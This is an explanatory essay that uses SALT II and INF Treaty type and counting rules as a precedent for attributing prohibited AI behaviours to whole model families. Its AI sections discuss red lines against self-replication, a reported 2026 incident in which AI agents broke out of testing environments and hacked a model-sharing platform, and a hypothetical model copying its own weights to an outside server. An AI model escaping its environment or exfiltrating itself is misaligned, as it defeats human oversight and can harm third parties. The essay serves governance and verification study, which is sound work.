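# Arms control type rules and counting rules as precedent for attributing AI behaviors to whole model families

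## Why treaties count types of weapon, and what the equivalent would be for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote type rules and counting rules into their nuclear arms treaties because neither could examine the other's weapons one by one. Analysts could count missile silos, the underground shafts that house land-based missiles, in satellite photographs, but the photographs did not show how many nuclear warheads each missile carried. The two governments could observe flight tests, so they agreed to treat what one missile had done in a test as true of every missile of its type.

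Governments that want to prohibit certain AI behaviors also have too many items to check, because one AI model can run inside thousands of products. Whether the missile rules are a usable precedent depends on what those rules did and on what would count as a "type" of AI.

### What satellites could and could not see

A re-entry vehicle is the cone-shaped container that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere. The first long-range missiles carried one each. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A missile with ten of them can strike ten separate targets, but in its silo it looks the same from above as a missile with one.

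The two sides checked compliance with their treaties through what diplomats called national technical means, which were a state's own satellites, radars and signal interception, used without entering the other state. Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, traced the phrase to the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s. In *The Faces of Verification*, Perry (1977) recounted how Washington officially pressed for on-site inspection until 1970, when Moscow rejected it outright. He thought national technical means could confirm the number of launchers, the digging of new silos and the testing of missiles, but he called their ability to tell a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead "nonexistent".

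Inspectors could have checked a missile's warheads by looking under its nose cone. But Lowenthal (1982) pointed out in *The START Proposal*, a study for the US Congress, that inspections would have to be comprehensive and repeated to remove doubts about added warheads. He expected the Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, to refuse such inspections.

Re-entry vehicles were easier to observe in flight tests than in silos, because radar can follow their release from the "bus", the platform that carries them. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, had told the Senate that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them to build up a record. The United States therefore argued, in Lowenthal's summary, that each side should presume a missile carried the largest number of re-entry vehicles seen in tests, since nobody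 could determine the number on a missile in its silo. This presumption depended on what the tests revealed, and Perry warned that a country could conduct its tests skillfully enough to hide a MIRV capability.

A *type* is a class of weapon that a treaty defines by stated features. Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, usually called SALT II, an intercontinental missile counted as a new type if it differed from those already tested in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload). Neither country ratified SALT II, though both honored its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

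A *type rule* treats every item of a type as having a property once one item of that type has shown it. A *distinguishing feature* is an observable difference that exempts an item from the rule, such as the visible lack of any means of releasing weapons on a bomber rebuilt as a tanker.

A *counting rule* sets how many units an item counts as toward a limit, regardless of what it carries. The warheads a treaty assigns to a missile this way are its *attributed warheads*, and their number can differ widely from the real one. The American Minuteman III had been flight-tested with up to seven re-entry vehicles, but the United States reportedly deployed it with no more than three. Lowenthal calculates that 550 of these missiles carried 1,650 warheads but would have counted as 3,850 under a strict rule based on the tested maximum.

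### Three uses of a test result

The Cold War treaties contain three answers to what should happen to a type once it is known to have a property, and they differ a good deal in severity.

The mildest consequence is that the item counts toward a limit. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted toward the ceilings for MIRVed weapons, though the country could keep them all if it stayed within those ceilings. START I (1991), as reproduced in the United States Department of State's *START Treaty*, applied the same method to warheads by counting each missile of a new type as carrying the maximum number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on that type.

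A treaty can also allow a type of weapon but cap it at the level already reached in tests. In SALT II, the parties agreed not to test or deploy any existing type of intercontinental missile with more re-entry vehicles than that type had carried in a test by May 1, 1979. For the one new type that each side could build, the cap was ten, the highest number that either side had tested on any intercontinental missile.

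The harshest type rules ban the whole type. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished whole classes of ground-launched missile, and tests helped decide which missiles belonged to them. If a country had flight-tested or deployed one missile for weapon delivery, then "all missiles of that type shall be considered to be weapon-delivery vehicles" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). A ban can also name a specific missile. In SALT II, the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the missile that Americans called the SS-16, and not to build its third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle.

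Wrongly attributing a property to a whole type does more harm when the consequence is harsher. Under a counting rule, the owner loses some of its allowance, while under a ban it loses every item of the type, including those that never had the property.

### How an AI product is built up

A missile leaves the factory as a more or less finished object. An AI product has several layers, and different people may control them.

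A developer first trains a base model, which is a neural network, on a very large body of text, computer code and often images. The network's weights, commonly many billions of numbers, store what it learns. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, decline some requests and use software tools. Each resulting fixed set of weights is a *version*. A developer may release several versions in a year, sometimes under the same name.

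A *derivative* is a model that someone makes from another one. They can continue training the original weights, which requires a copy of them, or train a different network on the original's outputs, which requires only access to those outputs. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can produce derivatives without telling the developer.

A *deployment* is a version used in a product or service, together with its instructions, tools and safeguards. The instructions are usually text that the operator writes and the user never sees. Tools might include web search, an email account or the ability to run commands on a computer. Safeguards are often separate programs that screen requests and answers, and an operator can switch them on or off without changing the weights. A *configuration* is the exact combination of version, instructions, tools, safeguards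 and settings under which someone observes a behavior.

Suppose a company sells a model called Kestrel 2. It has made three versions from one base model: the January release, a May update and a variant for programmers. It offers each version in four deployments: a public chat service, a bare API for software developers, an agent that runs commands on the customer's machine, and a government edition with fewer safeguards. Customers can choose between short and long reasoning and turn web access on or off. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 48 configurations, before customers add their own instructions or tools.

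The name is also a poor guide to what belongs together. A *model family* can mean the models that descend from one base model, or the models that a company sells under one name. Suppose that the company also sells a cheaper Kestrel 2 Mini, and that it has published the weights of the January release. The two definitions then give different groups:

| Model | Descends from the Kestrel 2 base model? | Sold as Kestrel 2? |
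|---|---|---|
| January, May and programmers' versions | Yes | Yes |
| Kestrel 2 Mini, a smaller network trained on Kestrel 2's answers | No | Yes |
| An outside firm's model, made by further training on the published weights | Yes | No |
| A rival's model, trained on answers collected from Kestrel 2 | No | No |

The rival's model is a derivative of Kestrel 2 and falls outside the family on either definition.

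### Red lines and the state of the talks

An AI *red line* is an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behavior or use. The best-known campaign for red lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025 and manage. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urge governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026.

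The organizers distinguish red lines on uses from red lines on behaviors. Giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons would be a prohibited use. Their examples of prohibited behaviors include systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorization, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organizers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive hacking, came up at every workshop they held. This is some evidence of agreement on topics, but agreeing on a text would take much more.

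UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026).

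Later that month the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting and the American position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

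Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026), but they concluded no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

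One substantive commitment emerged from Shenzhen, at least by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The commitment's scope is unclear because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" in the interview. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By early December, governments had announced no general agreement of the kind the campaign seeks.

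Bessent's version is a red line on use. It binds the people who command armed forces, whatever model they use, and a breach by one commander implies nothing about other copies of the software. Red lines on behavior are different because the evidence of a breach will usually come from one model in one setting.

### The question for a model-family rule

Suppose a red line prohibits a model from copying its own weights to an outside server, and the May version of Kestrel 2 does this while running as an agent with long reasoning and web access. Which other configurations should the parties deem to have the prohibited behavior?

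The narrowest answer covers only that configuration. A wider one covers all 16 configurations of the May version, because they share the same weights. Successively wider answers cover all 48 configurations of the three versions, then everything sold as Kestrel 2, and then the derivatives too, including models whose makers have no connection with the company. The parties would also have to choose a consequence. They could count the affected models toward a limit, restrict what their owners may do with them, or ban them.

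What an incident proves depends on whether it is meant to show a *capability*, which is something a system can do, for example when a skilled tester tries hard to get it to, or a *tendency*, which is what it does when nobody pushes it. If testers give Kestrel 2 the necessary passwords, tell it to copy itself and watch it succeed, that one success establishes a capability. A tendency is a rate, such as Kestrel 2 copying itself unasked in 3 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. One occurrence proves that the rate is above zero but gives little information about its size. Failing to see the behavior can also mislead. If the tasks are independent, a tester who ran 100 of them would have a 74 percent chance (0.997 to the power of 100) of never seeing it, and after 1,000 tasks the chance would still be about 5 percent.

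Current proposals do not always separate behaviors from capabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists self-replication under behaviors, but its example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating" without authorization, and a model can have that capability without ever using it. To prohibit only what a model does unprompted, drafters would have to say so in the text and specify the rate that counts as a violation and the number of trials needed to measure it.

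## How SALT II counted missile types tested with multiple warheads

The Interim Agreement of 1972, the part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, limited missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) but had no rule for multiple warheads. NATO (1973) gave the ceilings on land-based launchers as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and noted that the agreement did not significantly constrain missile quality. Lowenthal attributes the decision to limit launchers partly to what each side could monitor. A country could replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying several warheads without changing its launcher total. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), traces the large growth in Soviet warheads during the 1970s to multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which SALT I had left unconstrained.

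Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have 1,320 MIRVed systems. That ceiling was of little use without a method for deciding which missiles were MIRVed, and negotiators argued over it for years. American diplomats wanted one test to settle the status of a whole type. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Jimmy Carter in September 1977 that Moscow had made a concession by agreeing to count all missiles of a type if one had been "tested even once" with MIRVs. Carter replied that the concession was not one-sided, because otherwise somebody would have to check every missile. The exchange appears in the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977).

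Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The following January, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. Each government then announced that it would comply as long as the other did, so the rules were political commitments and never became binding law.

### The missile rule and the launcher rule

Article II(5) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) and its agreed statements contain two type rules, one for missiles and one for launchers.

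Under the missile rule, a missile counts as MIRVed if its owner has flight-tested that type with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with only one. The Soviet Union had versions of its SS-18 with one, eight and ten warheads, and every SS-18 counted as MIRVed. Re-entry vehicles are independently targetable if the missile can send them to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories. A missile that only scatters several of them around one target does not qualify. The parties also listed by name the seven types that counted as MIRVed on the day of signature, which settled the status of existing missiles.

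The launcher rule is easier to trigger. If a launcher contains or launches a MIRVed missile, the parties deem it, along with all launchers of its type, to have been "developed and tested" for such missiles. Together, the two rules could cover missiles and launchers for which there was no direct evidence of MIRVs. After one SS-19 flew with several re-entry vehicles, every SS-19 counted as a MIRVed missile. Placing an SS-19 in a silo then made every silo of that design count as a MIRVed launcher, even one that held an older missile without MIRVs.

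Test and training launchers did not count toward either side's total, so a silo at a test range could determine the status of its whole type without adding to that total. To stop either side from hiding a reserve force at its test ranges, the parties agreed not to increase the number of these launchers by 15 percent or more, and not to convert them into operational ones.

A launcher stayed in the count until its owner dismantled, destroyed or converted it under agreed procedures. The owner could not remove it just by declaring that the missile inside had changed. The two sides were to work out the procedures in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegates had met to discuss compliance since the SALT I agreements.

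SALT II limited launchers, as SALT I had, but added ceilings for MIRVed launchers. The totals below are sums of the figures the two governments declared in the *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) and its companion documents.

| Ceiling | What counted toward it | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 | All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
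| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed land-based missiles | 550 | 608 |

(Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft would also have counted, but neither side had any.)

A silo for an SS-17, which had at most four warheads, counted as one toward the limit of 820, as did a silo for an SS-18 with ten. These totals did not count attributed warheads, as START I later did. Both countries were also well below the MIRV ceilings when they signed, so wrongly classing a launcher as MIRVed reduced the number its owner could still add but did not force it to scrap anything.

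### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule was hardest to apply at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. An American intelligence estimate published by the document archive The Black Vault put 120 launchers for SS-11 missiles there in October 1972. According to the estimate, the missiles might have been meant for targets in Europe, though they could reach the United States.

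By 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of the design that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. That September, Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the difficulty to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in a memorandum titled *SALT MIRV Verification*. Intelligence indicated that some of the silos held SS-19s and others SS-11s, but there was no hard evidence on the mix. Soviet negotiators in Geneva had just said that more of the silos held non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones. They were willing to count all other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers toward the 1,320 limit, but wanted the two fields treated as a special case.

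Iklé thought this was good news. In Geneva, Moscow had accepted the American position on launchers for the first time, and the problem of old missiles in new silos turned out to affect only two places. But if the Soviet account was accurate, a strict rule would misclassify more than 90 of the 180 launchers.

Carter raised the two missile fields with Gromyko on September 23, 1977, and said that the proposed ceiling of 820 would have to include them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Gromyko's reply a few days later. He called the problem "artificially contrived" and said that American satellites could see the specific features of MIRVed launchers. The Soviet Union would nevertheless count all the launchers in both fields, a decision he called quite painful. In return, he relied on Carter's assurance that the United States would not seek a separate limit on how many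 of the heavy SS-18s could have MIRVs.

Gromyko maintained to the end that the silos were distinguishable, and the American side maintained that they were not. The Soviet Union gave way because it wanted the rest of the agreement and got something in return. The final text names the two areas and includes all their launchers in the MIRV totals, without settling who was right. The 180 launchers there would take up 22 percent of the 820 allowed.

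The parties tried to prevent the same argument from arising again. If either side built, converted or significantly altered a launcher after the treaty entered into force, an observer had to be able to tell from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Submarines had to be distinguishable in the same way. Work already under way was exempt, so neither side had to rebuild a silo to satisfy the rule.

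### The table of tested warheads

The type rules settled which launchers were MIRVed. The cap on warheads for existing land-based missiles came from a separate provision, Article IV(10). The parties recorded the highest number of re-entry vehicles that each MIRVed type had carried in a flight test:

| Missile | Owner | Based | Most re-entry vehicles in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | On land | 7 |
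| Poseidon C-3 | United States | On submarines | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | On submarines | 7 |
| SS-17 (Soviet name RS-16) | Soviet Union | On land | 4 |
| SS-19 (RS-18) | Soviet Union | On land | 6 |
| SS-18 (RS-20) | Soviet Union | On land | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (RSM-50) | Soviet Union | On submarines | 7 |

These numbers were caps on each type of land-based missile. Any submarine missile, however, could have up to fourteen re-entry vehicles, the highest number either country had tested on one, so the Soviet Union could have doubled the number on its SS-N-18.

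Minuteman III had a lower cap than its entry in the table. The United States declared that it would not test or deploy the missile with more than the three re-entry vehicles it already carried while the treaty was in force. The Soviet Union could not confirm the number in the silos, but it could accept the statement with little risk because 550 Minuteman III launchers counted as 550 whether each missile had three warheads or seven. Lowenthal expected that neither side would easily accept such a statement in a treaty with much lower limits, where a country would gain more from cheating.

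SALT II limited the release maneuvers a missile could perform in a test, because a cap covering only the re-entry vehicles that left the missile would have been easy to evade. The bus turns and adjusts its speed before each release, so a country could load ten re-entry vehicles, have the bus perform fourteen such maneuvers, and learn most of what it needed to know about a fourteen-warhead version. In any test after May 1, 1979, the number of "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" could not exceed the maximum for that type, whether or not each one released a re-entry vehicle. Releasing decoys did not count, provided that it looked different from releasing a warhead.

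Lowenthal notes reports that the Soviet Union had tested the SS-18 in a way that would let it dispense 14 re-entry vehicles, four more than the table lists for it.

A side could also fit more warheads on a missile by making them lighter. The parties agreed that no re-entry vehicle on an existing type of MIRVed land-based missile could weigh less than the lightest one already tested on that type. If an existing missile had only one re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight. This second rule kept either side from fielding a nominally single-warhead missile with a lot of spare lifting capacity, and it later became part of the dispute over the SS-25.

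### Why tests were good evidence

All these provisions relied on tests to indicate what a country could use in a war. Senator John Glenn doubted that they would. In a closed hearing in November 1977, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), he imagined a missile with room for 50 or 75 small warheads. Its owner could test it with four or five, and American radars would detect only those. "So, I can see a testing program that once again is nonverifiable," he said.

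Secretary of State Cyrus Vance answered that the owner would then have to rely on a system it had never tested, which he called a "terribly big risk". He thus conceded that a test can hide spare capacity. But a country cannot easily hide the work of turning that capacity into a weapon it trusts. The rule on release maneuvers helps here, because an owner who wants to rehearse the fiftieth release has to make the bus perform the maneuver for it.

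In 1979 Harold Brown gave the Senate a figure of 20 to 30 tests, which quantified Vance's argument. A series that long gives an observer many chances to detect forbidden activity. Suppose that the United States had only a 10 percent chance of recognizing a forbidden feature in any one test, and that the tests were independent. It would then have about an 88 percent chance of recognizing the feature at least once over 20 tests (1 − 0.9²⁰), and about a 96 percent chance over 30. Real tests are not independent, since a method of concealment that works once will probably work again, but the long series still made secret development much riskier than a single secret flight.

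Paul Warnke, who had succeeded Iklé and led the American delegation, argued in a February 1978 report to the committee that even uncertain detection could deter cheating. American analysts called a slightly less than 50 percent chance of detection "low confidence", but a Soviet planner considering cheating would probably see the same odds as high risk, and would not know how good American monitoring was.

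The treaty allowed each side to build one new type of land-based missile, and its rules for that type closely fit Brown's range. Each side could vary the design during early flights but had to settle it by the twenty-fifth launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. The highest number of re-entry vehicles tested by then became the cap for the type, which could not exceed ten.

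Test evidence had two weaknesses that the 20 to 30 flights did not fix. The first was its age. Lowenthal points out that the Soviet missiles already in service had completed their main test series, so the Soviet Union would test them only occasionally and the United States would get fewer chances to learn anything new about them.

Carter identified the other weakness in his second talk with Gromyko. A country could test a new missile with one warhead, then fit it with a MIRV system it had already proved on a different missile, without ever testing the two together. He therefore argued for a ban on testing all new land-based missiles, with or without MIRVs. Gromyko was surprised that the U.S. might have difficulty telling missiles with MIRVs from those without them during tests. "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" he asked, according to the State Department record.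 The final treaty restricted all new types of land-based missile, with one exception for each side.

### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

During a test flight, a missile sends performance data, called telemetry, to its engineers by radio. The United States and the Soviet Union intercepted each other's telemetry. If a country encrypts its telemetry, others can still record it but may not be able to read it.

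SALT II let each side transmit telemetry by any method, including encryption, but neither could deliberately deny the other side telemetry, by encryption or otherwise, "whenever such denial impedes verification" of the treaty. This compromise was likely to cause disagreement because the parties did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. Whether a test broke the rule depended on what the other side needed to know and whether it could find that out in some other way.

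Critics in the United States frequently accused the Soviet Union of encrypting signals from its missile tests to impede verification. Lowenthal (1982) records that American officials denied the encryption had done so. The two positions are easier to reconcile because encryption obscured some facts more than others. Radar and other sensors can observe the release of re-entry vehicles, even when a missile comes down on Soviet territory. Throw-weight is much harder to determine, because analysts have to follow the flight from launch to re-entry and work backward from the signals. Encryption therefore threatened verification of the rules that defined a missile type more than verification of the rule that classified a type as MIRVed.

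A side that felt obstructed could complain to the Standing Consultative Commission, which was a forum for negotiation and could not issue a verdict. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that neither side could publish the commission's proceedings without the other's consent. He thought the secrecy had made the exchanges more candid, but acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

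The treaty required the parties to announce launches of intercontinental missiles in advance, except for single launches that stayed within their own territory, so it did not guarantee that a monitor would know a test was coming. In 1979, Glenn was considering a reservation that would have required notice of all missile tests, according to the press report *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

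### How an aircraft could escape its type

Type rules create a difficulty when an owner builds similar machines for different jobs. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers for aerial refueling. They shared an airframe with the Myasishchev heavy bomber, which Americans called the Bison, and SALT II counted every bomber of a listed type as a heavy bomber.

An airplane was exempt from the rule only if it had "functionally related observable differences" from the bombers of that type. The differences had to be physical, and the other side had to be able to observe them with its own satellites and other national technical means, with some cooperation from the owner if necessary. They also had to indicate that the plane could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. A new coat of paint would not qualify because it has nothing to do with bombing, and removing a bomb-aiming computer would not qualify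 because no satellite would see it.

The Soviet Union promised to give the 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, but the obligation put the burden on the owner. The Soviet Union would have had to alter the tankers so that they visibly could not drop bombs, without the United States first having to prove that they could.

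The parties accepted a weaker kind of difference where a mistake would matter less. Under SALT II, a bomber equipped with cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometers counted toward both the 1,320 ceiling and the overall ceiling. B-52s without such missiles could be left out of the 1,320 if they looked different from the outside, even if the difference did not show that they were unable to carry the missiles. They still counted as heavy bombers in the overall total, so a mistake about a plane's category could affect only the 1,320 count.

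A similar rule applied to cruise missiles. If one missile could fly more than 600 kilometers, all missiles of its type counted as long-range, except shorter-range versions with externally visible design differences. Range meant the distance a missile could fly before its fuel ran out, even if no test had gone that far. A test beyond 600 kilometers was enough to establish the capability, but shorter tests did not rule it out.

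The negotiators had more trouble deciding whether a missile's test in one setting should count against it in another. Carter acknowledged to Gromyko that the United States had launched one cruise missile from the ground, sea and air, "because they were the same missile". He wanted to continue testing from aircraft. Gromyko objected that a missile proven in the air could soon be in mass production for ships and ground launchers, "like pancakes". He did not get his way. The treaty's protocol, a set of temporary limits due to expire at the end of 1981, would have banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea but not testing them.

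The parties exempted another Soviet aircraft by name, the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. They agreed that in its current form it was a different type from the bomber and did not need functionally related observable differences, and that this set no precedent for other aircraft. As with the missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, which they did count, they settled an awkward case by naming it instead of relying on the general rule alone.

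### The five percent rule and the SS-25

An owner might also try to escape a type rule by changing a missile slightly and renaming it. SALT II prevented this for land-based missiles by defining a new type as one that differed from existing missiles by more than five percent in size or weight, or at all in number of stages or kind of propellant. The length of a 20-meter missile, for example, could change by up to one meter without making it a new type.

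The parties made an exception for changes that reduced a missile's capability. If a country removed some re-entry vehicles or decoys, the missile's throw-weight could fall by more than five percent without making it a new type. The country could also load less propellant along with the lighter payload. Without this exception, a missile with some of its warheads removed might have counted as a forbidden new type.

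A modified missile that stayed within the definition's five percent limit kept its type's status, including the maximum number of re-entry vehicles tested on that type. A missile that exceeded the limit counted as a new type, and each side was allowed only one. A side that had already used its allowance therefore had a strong reason to describe its next missile as a modernization of an old one.

Measurements could not always distinguish related missiles. The Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, shared components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. Glenn had pointed out in 1977 that adding a third stage to an SS-20 could turn it into an SS-16. According to the official history printed with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the SS-16 was banned outright because the United States would have had great difficulty telling the two missiles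 apart if the Soviet Union had deployed both. Even after the ban, a list of alleged Soviet violations in the Congressional Record in the 1980s included the covert deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16s at the Plesetsk test range.

The most serious dispute over the definition concerned the SS-25, a single-warhead mobile missile that the Soviet Union began testing in the early 1980s. Moscow had already declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its one new type. It described the SS-25 as a modernized version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three stages and solid propellant, so the question was whether their other differences exceeded the five percent limits. The Reagan administration judged that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than five percent, which made it a second new type and a violation. The Soviet government insisted that the changes were within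 the permitted range.

The administration also argued that the SS-25 broke the treaty even if it was an SS-13. For an existing type with a single re-entry vehicle, the treaty required the re-entry vehicle to account for at least half of the throw-weight, and American analysts concluded that the SS-25's did not.

Both arguments rested on throw-weight, which foreign monitors found hardest to measure and for which they most needed readable telemetry. The administration complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting the SS-25's telemetry too. Both arguments also required a figure for the SS-13, which the Soviet Union had developed long before anyone had agreed on a five percent rule. The numerical threshold led to disputes about the numbers, which the commission had no power to rule on, although it had looked like a way to avoid arguments about whether two missiles were really the same.

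Ronald Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment to observe SALT II, but in June 1985 he decided to keep respecting the limits for the time being. In May 1986 he abandoned them and announced that future decisions about American nuclear forces would depend on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure".

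## How the INF Treaty banned whole types on the evidence of tests

In December 1987, nineteen months after giving up the SALT II limits, Reagan signed the INF Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warheads they carried. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to comply and the United States destroyed 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

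Of the treaties with type rules, the INF Treaty is the most like an AI red line. If a missile met the treaty's definition, its owner had to give up every missile of that type and every launcher of the type that fired it.

### Missiles banned by name and missiles banned by test

The two governments banned most of their existing missiles by listing them in Article III, which names the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, among others. No test result could take a missile off the list. This caused controversy in the Soviet Union over the SS-23, or Oka, according to *INF Treaty*, a summary by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In the Soviet view, the missile had never flown 500 kilometers in a test and was on the list only because the Americans insisted.

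For missiles built later, the negotiators wrote a set of type rules into Article VII:

| What one item has done, or can do | What follows for its type |
|---|---|
| A missile has flown in a test, or entered service, as a weapon | All missiles of that type count as weapons |
| A ground-launched missile has a range between 500 and 5,500 km | All ground-launched missiles of that type fall within the ban |
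| A launcher has been through a test with a ground-launched missile | All launchers of that type count as tested for such missiles |
| A launcher has held or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile | All launchers of that type count as launchers of that missile |

The INF Treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was the farthest it had flown in a test. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, as in SALT II. Cruise missiles steer like aircraft and can come down well short of that distance, so, as the Congressional Research Service explains, one flight would rarely provide enough data to estimate it. Analysts would also want to know the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

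The legal status of a new ballistic missile therefore depended on flights that other countries could observe, while that of a cruise missile depended on its design. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann says that Russia's 9M723 ballistic missile can almost certainly fly more than 500 kilometers, but Russia originally tested it below that distance, so it passed as compliant. A cruise missile that could fly as far would have been illegal from the start, though outsiders might have been unable to tell.

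The treaty did not ban missiles for ships and aircraft, which developers often find cheaper and easier to test on land. Article VII therefore did not count a cruise missile as ground-launched if its owner fired it at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. But the exemption covered only a missile "not … to be used in a ground-based mode". That condition depended on the owner's plans for the missile, which a satellite can't photograph the way it can a fixed launcher.

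Article II defines fifteen terms, including "cruise missile", "deployment area" and "transit", but not "type", although the rules in Article VII all depend on that term.

### How one long flight could exempt a missile

Type rules can also exempt a missile from a ban. During the Senate's debate on the treaty in 1988, some members worried that the Soviet Union might fly a new ballistic missile once beyond 5,500 kilometers and then test it at the shorter ranges the treaty was supposed to rule out. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, confirmed that this would be legal. A single flight beyond 5,500 kilometers would make the missile strategic, and later flights at shorter ranges would not bring it under the ban, however many there were.

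The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee. The missile could still count as a new type within the ban if the long flight used a different configuration (the combination of booster stages, bus and re-entry vehicles) from the shorter flights. Under this reading, an owner could not fly a missile a long way with one light warhead and then claim the exemption for a heavier version with several. The letter left open whether Moscow agreed.

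Russia's RS-26 later raised almost exactly this problem. The Congressional Research Service lists four tests: a failure in 2011, a flight of about 5,800 kilometers in May 2012, and flights of about 2,050 kilometers in October 2012 and June 2013. The first three missiles reportedly carried a single warhead each, and the fourth may have carried several. Under Glitman's answer, the May 2012 flight cleared the whole type, but under the State Department's letter, the missile tested in June 2013 might have been a separate, prohibited type. The United States never formally accused Russia over the RS-26, so nobody had to choose between the two readings.

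The letter is somewhat relevant to AI because it tied a test result to a configuration rather than to everything with the same name. Someone drafting a rule for model families could do the same, and would probably also face an owner who preferred the broader reading whenever it favored them.

### The American case against the 9M729

The treaty's last and most serious dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. Russia began testing it in 2008. American officials briefed Congress on their concerns in 2011, raised them with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014.

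They were slow partly because of the exemption for fixed launchers. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told a House committee in December 2015 that Russia could have been developing a new missile for ships or aircraft, and that evidence of a ground-launched system built up only as the tests went on.

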